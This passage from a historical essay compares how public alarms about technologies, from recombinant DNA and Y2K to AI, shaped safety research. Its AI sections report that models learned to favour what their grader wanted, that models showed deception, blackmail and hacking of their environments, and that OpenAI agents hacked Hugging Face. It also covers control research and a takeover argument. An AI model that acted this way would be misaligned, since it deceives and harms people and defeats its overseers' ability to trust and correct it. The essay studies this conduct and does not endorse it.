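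Roose's complaint is about AI itself, and the record of AI warnings is mixed. Neither of the two famous documents of 2023 predicted a catastrophe by a particular date. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google that May to speak about its dangers, expected machines cleverer than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast false until 2043. But some groups set their danger thresholds much too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict precautions for models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, arguing that they might threaten human existence if badly misaligned. Meta had already published a model above that threshold, Llama 2, which people have used ever since without a catastrophe. It had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion pieces of text, which is about 8 × 10²³ calculations by the usual rule of six per parameter per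 piece.

Warnings without dates avoid this embarrassment, but nobody can test them. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give a date. In September 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, perhaps the least restrained title in this history. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what a system ends up wanting. They think a system much cleverer than people would pursue whatever it wanted, and people would lose. They call for an international halt to the research. If they are right, a milder title would understate the danger.

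Amodei answers that such pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He says his company's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike personalities from their training text and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. He still expects some models to behave in strange and destructive ways. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that today's models are poor evidence about a system able to outwit its makers, and that people may not get a second try.

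Amodei has more data for his side, and the book's certainty goes well beyond its evidence. But the two sides disagree more about how likely the worst outcome is and what to say in public than about how bad it would be. Neither has much evidence about which public messages work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme for mobilising them in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. Yet the resignation post that spread widely ten months later was about extinction. Fortune (2026) attributes the difference from Hinton's departure to the lack of a public backlash against AI in 2023 for his warning to build on.

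Some funders have become wary of work that spreads alarm. Manifund reports that the organisation running Tallinn's fund does not want to recommend grants for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse".

### Do stories of extinction crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI was causing harm today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its claim that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editorial assumed that attention to one danger takes attention away from the other, which is one of the few claims in the debate that researchers have tested experimentally.

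*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely different outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

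The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause a catastrophe | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
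| AI can cause a catastrophe | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause a catastrophe | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI can cause present harms | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause present harms | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Present harms are likely | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
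| Present harms would be serious | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Present harms would be serious | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. A change of 0.28 is 7 percent of the range of a five-point scale. The headlines did not reliably reduce worry about present harms, and most of the changes were increases. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

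One result does suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated present harms 0.42 points less serious. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold and did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each person about every kind of risk instead of one chosen at random. The third result deserves more weight, but the second is a reason not to treat the question as settled.

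The experiments also test only part of the *Nature* editorial's claim. People rated each danger on its own scale, so they could worry more about everything, but a minister with a fixed budget cannot spend more on everything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open how stories of extinction affect funding, regulation and the choice of experts. The British package of October 2026 is a small example of a government paying for both, since it included £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs along with the money for the institute.

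### What laboratories can now measure

In 2016, concerns about reward hacking were mostly about hypothetical cleaning robots. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, which tested whether training can teach a model to please its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose what the grader wanted.

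The experiment measures a behaviour that people could once only argue about. It also tests whether a model does good work to help the user or only to raise its score, which can look the same from outside. It does not show that such a model would seize power. But the safety problem has changed since the 2009 panel, whose members had no system they could test this way.

Amodei lists other behaviours that researchers have seen in AI models, including deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking their software environments. People who gave warnings in 2014 can reasonably say they expected something like this. Their critics can reply that the useful predictions came from technical papers that described a mechanism, while newspapers had mostly predicted armed robots.

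In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI turned to two outside organisations for help, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped to start and which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. OpenAI could get this help quickly because someone had paid for the research when it still sounded speculative. Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

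### Why Washington began testing models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its next model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes an analysis in which this amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

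The viral resignation post in September and the Hugging Face hack in July came too late to have led to an order signed in June. The older warnings had been public for years, and the same administration had dismissed them in Paris in early 2025. Bostrom's argument was no stronger in 2026 than in 2014, but the models were much more capable, so demonstrated capabilities are the more likely trigger.

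The warnings may still have affected what the government did once it decided to act. The United States had announced its own AI safety institute in November 2023, at the height of the alarm, and the institute survived the change of president under a new name. British officials, outside evaluators and the companies had also spent three years working out how to test models for dangerous abilities. An administration that wanted to inspect models in 2026 could use that work, as Italy had used other countries' Y2K repairs.

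The best evidence would be the reasons officials recorded at the time. In November 2026, The Information reported that the government was withholding information about an AI testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

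## What decided the outcomes

All of these subjects had a frightening story, but asteroid researchers got a permanent programme while those who studied runaway assemblers got almost nothing. The tables below show the conditions in which each alarm appeared and what later happened to the safety research. Nanotechnology has two rows because the grey goo scenario affected work on molecular manufacturing very differently from work on nanoparticles.

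| Case | Who raised the alarm | When technical work began | Could researchers measure the hazard? | Who gained from studying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, then campaigners and a mayor | Before the public alarm | Yes, with bacteria and mice | Biologists who wanted to resume experiments |
| Molecular manufacturing | Drexler, then Joy | After | No, because no machine existed | Almost nobody outside Drexler's circle |
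| Nanoparticles | Joy, Crichton and the press | Mostly after | Yes, with cells and animals | Toxicologists, and later chemists |
| Modified crops | Campaigners, the press and a few scientists | Before, with much more after | Yes, one crop and one harm at a time | Ecologists and regulators |
| Y2K | De Jager, the press and politicians | Before, with most of it during | Yes, by setting clocks forward | Consultants, auditors and managers who feared blame |
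| Nuclear winter | Sagan | Shortly before | Only in parts | Supporters of arms control |
| Asteroids | Astronomers, the press and film-makers | Before | Yes, by finding and tracking them | Astronomers, NASA and weapons laboratories |
| AI | Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Musk and others | Mostly after | Barely at first, much more since 2016 | AI companies and governments |

| Case | Money | People | Standing | Use |
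|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some, amount unknown | A few established biologists | Kept | NIH revised its rules repeatedly |
| Molecular manufacturing | Almost none | A handful | Poor | Almost none |
| Nanoparticles | Hundreds of millions of dollars in the US, little new money in Britain | More toxicologists and chemists | Good after early hostility | Uneven |
| Modified crops | Over €300 million from the EU | Unclear, and some may have stayed away | Damaged for some who reported harm | Greater in US regulation than in European policy |
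| Y2K | Hundreds of billions of dollars, nearly all for repairs | Many programmers, for a few years | Fell once little went wrong | Very high, since the work was the repairs |
| Nuclear winter | $5.5 million in 1986, then little until 2007 | Almost nobody by 1994 | Damaged, then partly recovered | Very little |
| Asteroids | $4 million in 2009, about $150 million in 2019 | A small, lasting group | Rose | A survey and a deflection test |
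| AI | About $7 million in 2015, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | About 600 technical researchers in 2025 | Rose, but still disputed | Companies and governments test models |

Research on molecular manufacturing and nuclear winter did worst. These hazards were also the hardest to measure, and few powerful people gained from studying them. Because these two problems mostly occurred together, the cases can't show which mattered more. In 2015 there was little to measure in AI safety either, but a rich donor paid for research anyway, so a determined patron may be able to keep a subject going until researchers have something to test.

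### Attention and existing budgets

Alarm brought in money, usually for work that specialists had already begun. The monarch studies, the extra $2 million for nuclear winter, the Y2K emergency fund and the first large AI safety grants all came soon after a scare. Most of these sums were modest. The big funding increases for work on asteroids and AI came years after the famous warnings, when funders had other reasons to pay.

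In Britain, fear of nanotechnology brought almost no new money, which is the clearest evidence against the attention hypothesis. Fear had more effect where a budget already existed, as in the American nanotechnology programme and the British AI taskforce. Alarm therefore seems to redirect public money more easily than it creates new budgets. Private donors such as Musk are an exception because they can give new money directly.

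Continued funding depended largely on having work left to do. NASA still had work after 2000, but the Y2K offices did not.

### From the frightening hazard to the measurable one

In four cases, researchers mostly studied something less dramatic than the story in the headlines. After the warnings about grey goo, they studied the toxicity of particles, and after those about "Frankenfood", they counted weeds and pollen. Biologists tested whether K-12 bacteria could survive in a gut rather than whether they could become monsters, and many AI researchers studied reward hacking rather than paperclip machines. With Y2K, asteroids and nuclear winter, specialists worked on the same danger that frightened the public.

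Replacing a frightening hazard with a measurable one usually helps research, since laboratories can't do much with a hazard they can't measure. But it can leave the original question unanswered. In nanotechnology, knowing how C60 damages a cell doesn't show whether a self-copying machine could spread out of control. AI did fairly well by comparison, because reward hacking is much closer to the paperclip problem. It is therefore useful for funders to ask how closely the measurable hazard resembles the frightening one.

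### Exclusion and anger

Boundary work did the most damage in molecular manufacturing, where chemists and lobbyists rejected the technology along with the scare story. The 2009 AI panel was milder, and many researchers later grew more worried as the technology improved, so working machines can apparently weaken this kind of exclusion. Drexler's supporters never had a working assembler to show, so nobody can tell whether one would have changed the chemists' minds.

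Being insiders protected Berg and Singer more than it protected Colvin. Her colleagues' fear of a backlash hurt her, although the same fear helped her win EPA funding. Fear of public opinion also encouraged the polyoma experiments and influenced their design.

Fear of blame had different effects depending on who would be blamed. It encouraged managers to spend money on Y2K, but may have discouraged biologists from reporting possible harms from modified crops. Astronomers responded better to embarrassment by starting to check one another's calculations while continuing to publish risks.

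Open polarisation was worst in the disputes over modified crops and nuclear winter, where an organised movement opposed a valuable product or policy. No one has an interest in defending asteroids, and the movement against nanotechnology that its researchers feared never grew very large. In AI, polarisation has so far blocked laws more than it has cut research budgets. Funding alone does not protect researchers from polarisation, which affected Rosi-Marshall even though governments had spent hundreds of millions on her field.

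### Why some research stopped

Reassuring results ended most research on the hazards of K-12. This was a success, because biologists had answered the question. Reassuring results had less effect elsewhere. The European Commission kept its compulsory feeding trials, and NASA went on to look for smaller asteroids. Nuclear winter research faded after the milder results, but the end of the Cold War explains the decline better.

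The preparedness paradox is the least supported explanation. It fits the way many people remember Y2K, but nobody has shown that this memory caused a later safety programme to lose funding. In recombinant DNA research, strict precautions were also followed by years without an accident. But tests on K-12 bacteria then gave independent evidence that they were harmless, so biologists did not have to guess what the precautions had prevented.

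### Tornado warnings and salted roads

Weather forecasters issue enough warnings for researchers to test whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false alarm rates, holding other conditions constant. Where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more.

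Better warnings over the period reduced deaths by an estimated 4 to 11 percent. But forecasters could not save lives just by issuing fewer warnings, because the benefit of fewer false alarms was about as large as the benefit of warning people earlier. The study inferred from casualties that people ignored warnings and did not observe this directly, so some unmeasured difference between areas might explain part of the result.

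In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned households soon after 17 tornadoes or severe storms between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done, completing 804 interviews. Their figures imply that if a county's false-alarm rate was 10 percentage points higher, a household's odds of taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower, and its odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39 percent lower.

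In the interviews, about 65 percent of respondents rated false alarms as very rare, at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official rate was above 50 percent in most of their areas. People's perceptions of how common false alarms were did not predict what they did. People may have learned to discount warnings without noticing, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way. Only 11 percent of the households called took part, which makes both explanations hard to check.

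A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people protected themselves, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. False-alarm rates in these counties averaged about 87 percent, and almost a third of participants lived where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false, so people there may have had little experience of accurate warnings. Together, the studies make a moderate false-alarm effect more likely than none, but they don't settle its size.

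An experiment can control false alarms directly. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), students managed a road company over 60 simulated winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000. Not salting cost nothing unless the roads froze, which brought a $5,000 penalty. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 percent, since a fifth of $5,000 is $1,000.

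Different groups had computers that recommended salt at different chances of freezing. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. The last column below adds the cost of salting to the penalties for anyone who always followed the advice.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
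| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

The cheapest advice was wrong on nearly two-thirds of the nights when it recommended salt. Someone who judged the computer's advice by its false alarms would have preferred the most expensive advice. The same reasoning applies to warnings about technology. When a precaution is cheap and the harm would be large, a sensible adviser will often warn of things that don't happen.

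*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) is based on an experiment that analysed data from 354 students. According to Lim and colleagues, reducing the false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. A press summary from InsuranceNewsNet, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, describes a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect. These descriptions could both be right if only large differences in the false-alarm rate matter. The rates in the experiment ran from 53 to 68 percent, so no participant had a computer that was usually correct.

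An earlier version of the game tested trust more directly. Students who got poor forecasts at first did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. Those who received advice stopped following it after three nights on average. Students who also saw the chance of freezing trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions. This supports NASA's practice of publishing the changing odds that an asteroid will hit, which lets people see a falling risk as new information instead of a mistake.

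### Why a technology warning is different

Nobody can learn a false-alarm rate from warnings about technology, because they come from different people about different dangers, and it may take decades to find out whether one was right. A person in Oklahoma, by contrast, may hear many tornado warnings, usually from the same forecasters, and learn within an hour whether each was right.

People may also misjudge single and repeated warnings in opposite ways. LeClerc reviews evidence that people often give too much weight to a small probability when someone describes it to them once, but less weight when they live through repeated chances and nothing happens. A new story about grey goo is a description, unlike the hundredth siren, which people judge from experience. If the evidence carries over, a single technology scare is more likely to produce overreaction than indifference.

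The audience also matters. Safety research depends mainly on funders, officials and other scientists, who can read a technical paper before deciding, whereas homeowners with a few minutes to reach a basement have to rely on the warning itself. The cases give little sign that many people grouped warnings about bacteria, computers and AI together as coming from "the experts" and stopped listening to all of them. Funding for AI safety grew fastest after the public had lived through the grey goo and Y2K warnings, and biologists were still willing to warn about mirror life.

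When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, about 41 percent described a reasonable prediction that didn't come true, and 35 percent described a warning that nobody should have given. The second group included people who thought forecasters had lied. This distinction probably also applies to warnings about technology. People who call Y2K a hoax make the same accusation, and a better explanation of uncertainty will not reassure someone who believes it.

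### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In a review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined how often governments act on dangers that turn out not to exist. They collected 88 examples from critics who thought regulators had overreacted. The agency had earlier asked industry representatives for such cases but received none it considered suitable.

Hansen and Tickner applied a strict definition of a false positive from *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67 percent, that the risk was absent. Hansen and Tickner checked each case against reviews by international bodies, then reviews by national agencies, and used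 individual studies if neither had published a review.

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The four false positives were the American responses to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that regulators should worry less about false alarms and more about dangers they miss.

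The small number of false alarms depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. Proving that something is safe is very difficult. At the time of the review, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had placed only one substance in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer in people. Uncertain cases therefore end up in the second row, which includes genetically modified organisms and the monarch butterfly. If we count only the 32 cases that the review settled as real or false, one in eight was false. If we add the 11 unregulated alarms and assume, for the sake of argument, that they were all false, the share rises to about one in three.

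An alarming story can affect research without changing any law, so a history of public alarm must include cases that a review of regulation could leave out. One is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Governments never restricted the vaccine, but British vaccination rates fell, and scientists carried out large studies that found no link.

Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the list so that others could try. The sample also comes from people looking for overreactions, so it can't show what share of all alarms are false. What regulators did is easier to count than what they prevented, since a product that nobody develops won't appear in a table like this. Cambridge Network reports that critics see precaution as a "blunt instrument" against new technologies.

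All four false positives led to large amounts of new work, which is the most relevant finding for safety research. One was the swine flu scare, which began when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The government planned to vaccinate the whole country and had vaccinated 40 million people when doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, among them. The epidemic never came, but the programme left behind a national disease surveillance system and research on a syndrome that doctors had barely understood.

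The swine flu case supports the attention hypothesis, but mostly for attention that came from official action. The alarm came from government scientists, who tried to prevent "gloom and doom" in the press. Regulators' decisions gave scientists a specific claim to test, which a novel about a plague would not have done. The research also followed serious harm. By mid-December 1976, officials had recorded 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths, though a few of those people might have fallen ill without the vaccine.

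### Asbestos and the cost of quiet warnings

Asbestos shows what can happen when specialists give accurate warnings that frighten almost nobody. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles were sharp and jagged under a microscope. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to its collection of early warnings pairs her report with Britain's decision to ban white asbestos a hundred years later.

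*Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, reports that a London doctor told a government inquiry in 1906 about a patient who said that the nine people he had once worked with were all dead, most at around thirty. Nobody checked the patient's account. The same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among textile workers. British officials looked again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to act, but by 1918 American and Canadian insurers had found enough to refuse cover.

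The first proper health study of asbestos workers came out 32 years after Deane's report, in 1930. It examined 363 people and found scarred lungs in two-thirds of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Government doctors could have done such a study much earlier, and workers breathed the dust in the meantime. The delay is the best evidence that a lack of alarm can hold back safety research as well as its use. Specialists did eventually get the study without a public panic, after other doctors published cases.

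After 1930, inaction was a bigger problem than ignorance. Britain introduced asbestos dust rules in 1931 but prosecuted only two firms under them in the next 37 years. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-term workers at an asbestos company had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer, despite attempts by the company's directors to suppress the result. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually killed within a year. Yet European asbestos imports kept growing until the mid-1970s.

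Television then helped bring about controls that the research had not. Programmes in 1971 and 1975 about a Yorkshire factory contributed to an official inquiry, which recommended stricter controls in 1979. The government had still not adopted them in 1982, when Yorkshire Television broadcast a two-hour film about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman who had developed mesothelioma after working at the factory for a few months. Doll, among others, called the film unscientific and emotional. The government responded to the film by adopting the inquiry's recommendations, and in 1984 it introduced licences and lowered the permitted exposure again.

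A Dutch study estimated that the Netherlands would have avoided some 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders in costs if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma, instead of in 1993. Greenpeace commissioned the study, so its figures need some caution, but even half those losses would far exceed the losses from most false alarms in this history. Gee, a former trade union safety adviser, was also hardly neutral about the industry, but the dates and medical findings do not depend on his opinion of it.

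The asbestos case is strong evidence that publicity helps, but weaker evidence that exaggeration does. Jefferson's illness was real, and doctors knew its cause. The film was vivid but stayed within the evidence, unlike Sagan's forecast for Kuwait or the predictions that Y2K would end civilisation. It also came after decades of research had made the danger clear. A frightening article in 1906 might have led to an earlier first health study, or the companies might have dismissed it as hysteria and used it to discredit the next inspector.

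Asbestos is also an extreme case. People remember it because the quiet warnings failed so badly. Historians have little reason to write about a fault that engineers quietly report and a company corrects.

### Removing one case at a time

Alarm can bring extra money, a conclusion that modified crops, nuclear winter and nanoparticles would support even without the AI case. Specialists had usually begun work before the loudest public warnings, as they had on recombinant DNA, modified crops, Y2K, nuclear winter and asteroids.

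The conclusion that measurement matters is a little less secure. If we leave out either molecular manufacturing or nuclear winter, the other case still suggests that research struggles when nobody can test the whole hazard. If we leave out both, we have no failed field for comparison. Without modified crops, Colvin's experience at Rice would still support the finding that colleagues may turn on a specialist with worrying data, but there would be little evidence of lasting harm to careers.

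The evidence for the stronger form of the discredit hypothesis, in which an alarm makes a whole subject disreputable, comes mostly from molecular manufacturing. Even there, the difficulty of the technology may explain the outcome instead. Nuclear winter is the next best example, but its decline had other causes. Y2K is the only case that supports the preparedness paradox. Recombinant DNA is the only clear case of research ending naturally because its results were reassuring.

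AI changes the overall picture more than any other case. AI safety began much as molecular manufacturing did, with people outside the scientific mainstream introducing the subject through a frightening story before almost any technical safety work existed. It now has more money than most of the other fields ever had. Without AI, molecular manufacturing would be the only case here with such a beginning, and someone might reasonably conclude that starting this way ruins a field.

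However, removing a case from the table doesn't remove its influence on the others. Colvin used the example of modified crops to argue for nanoparticle research, and AI researchers chose to meet at Asilomar partly because the biologists had met there. Some later fields may have done better because people in them had studied the earlier ones, so the eight cases are not independent tests.
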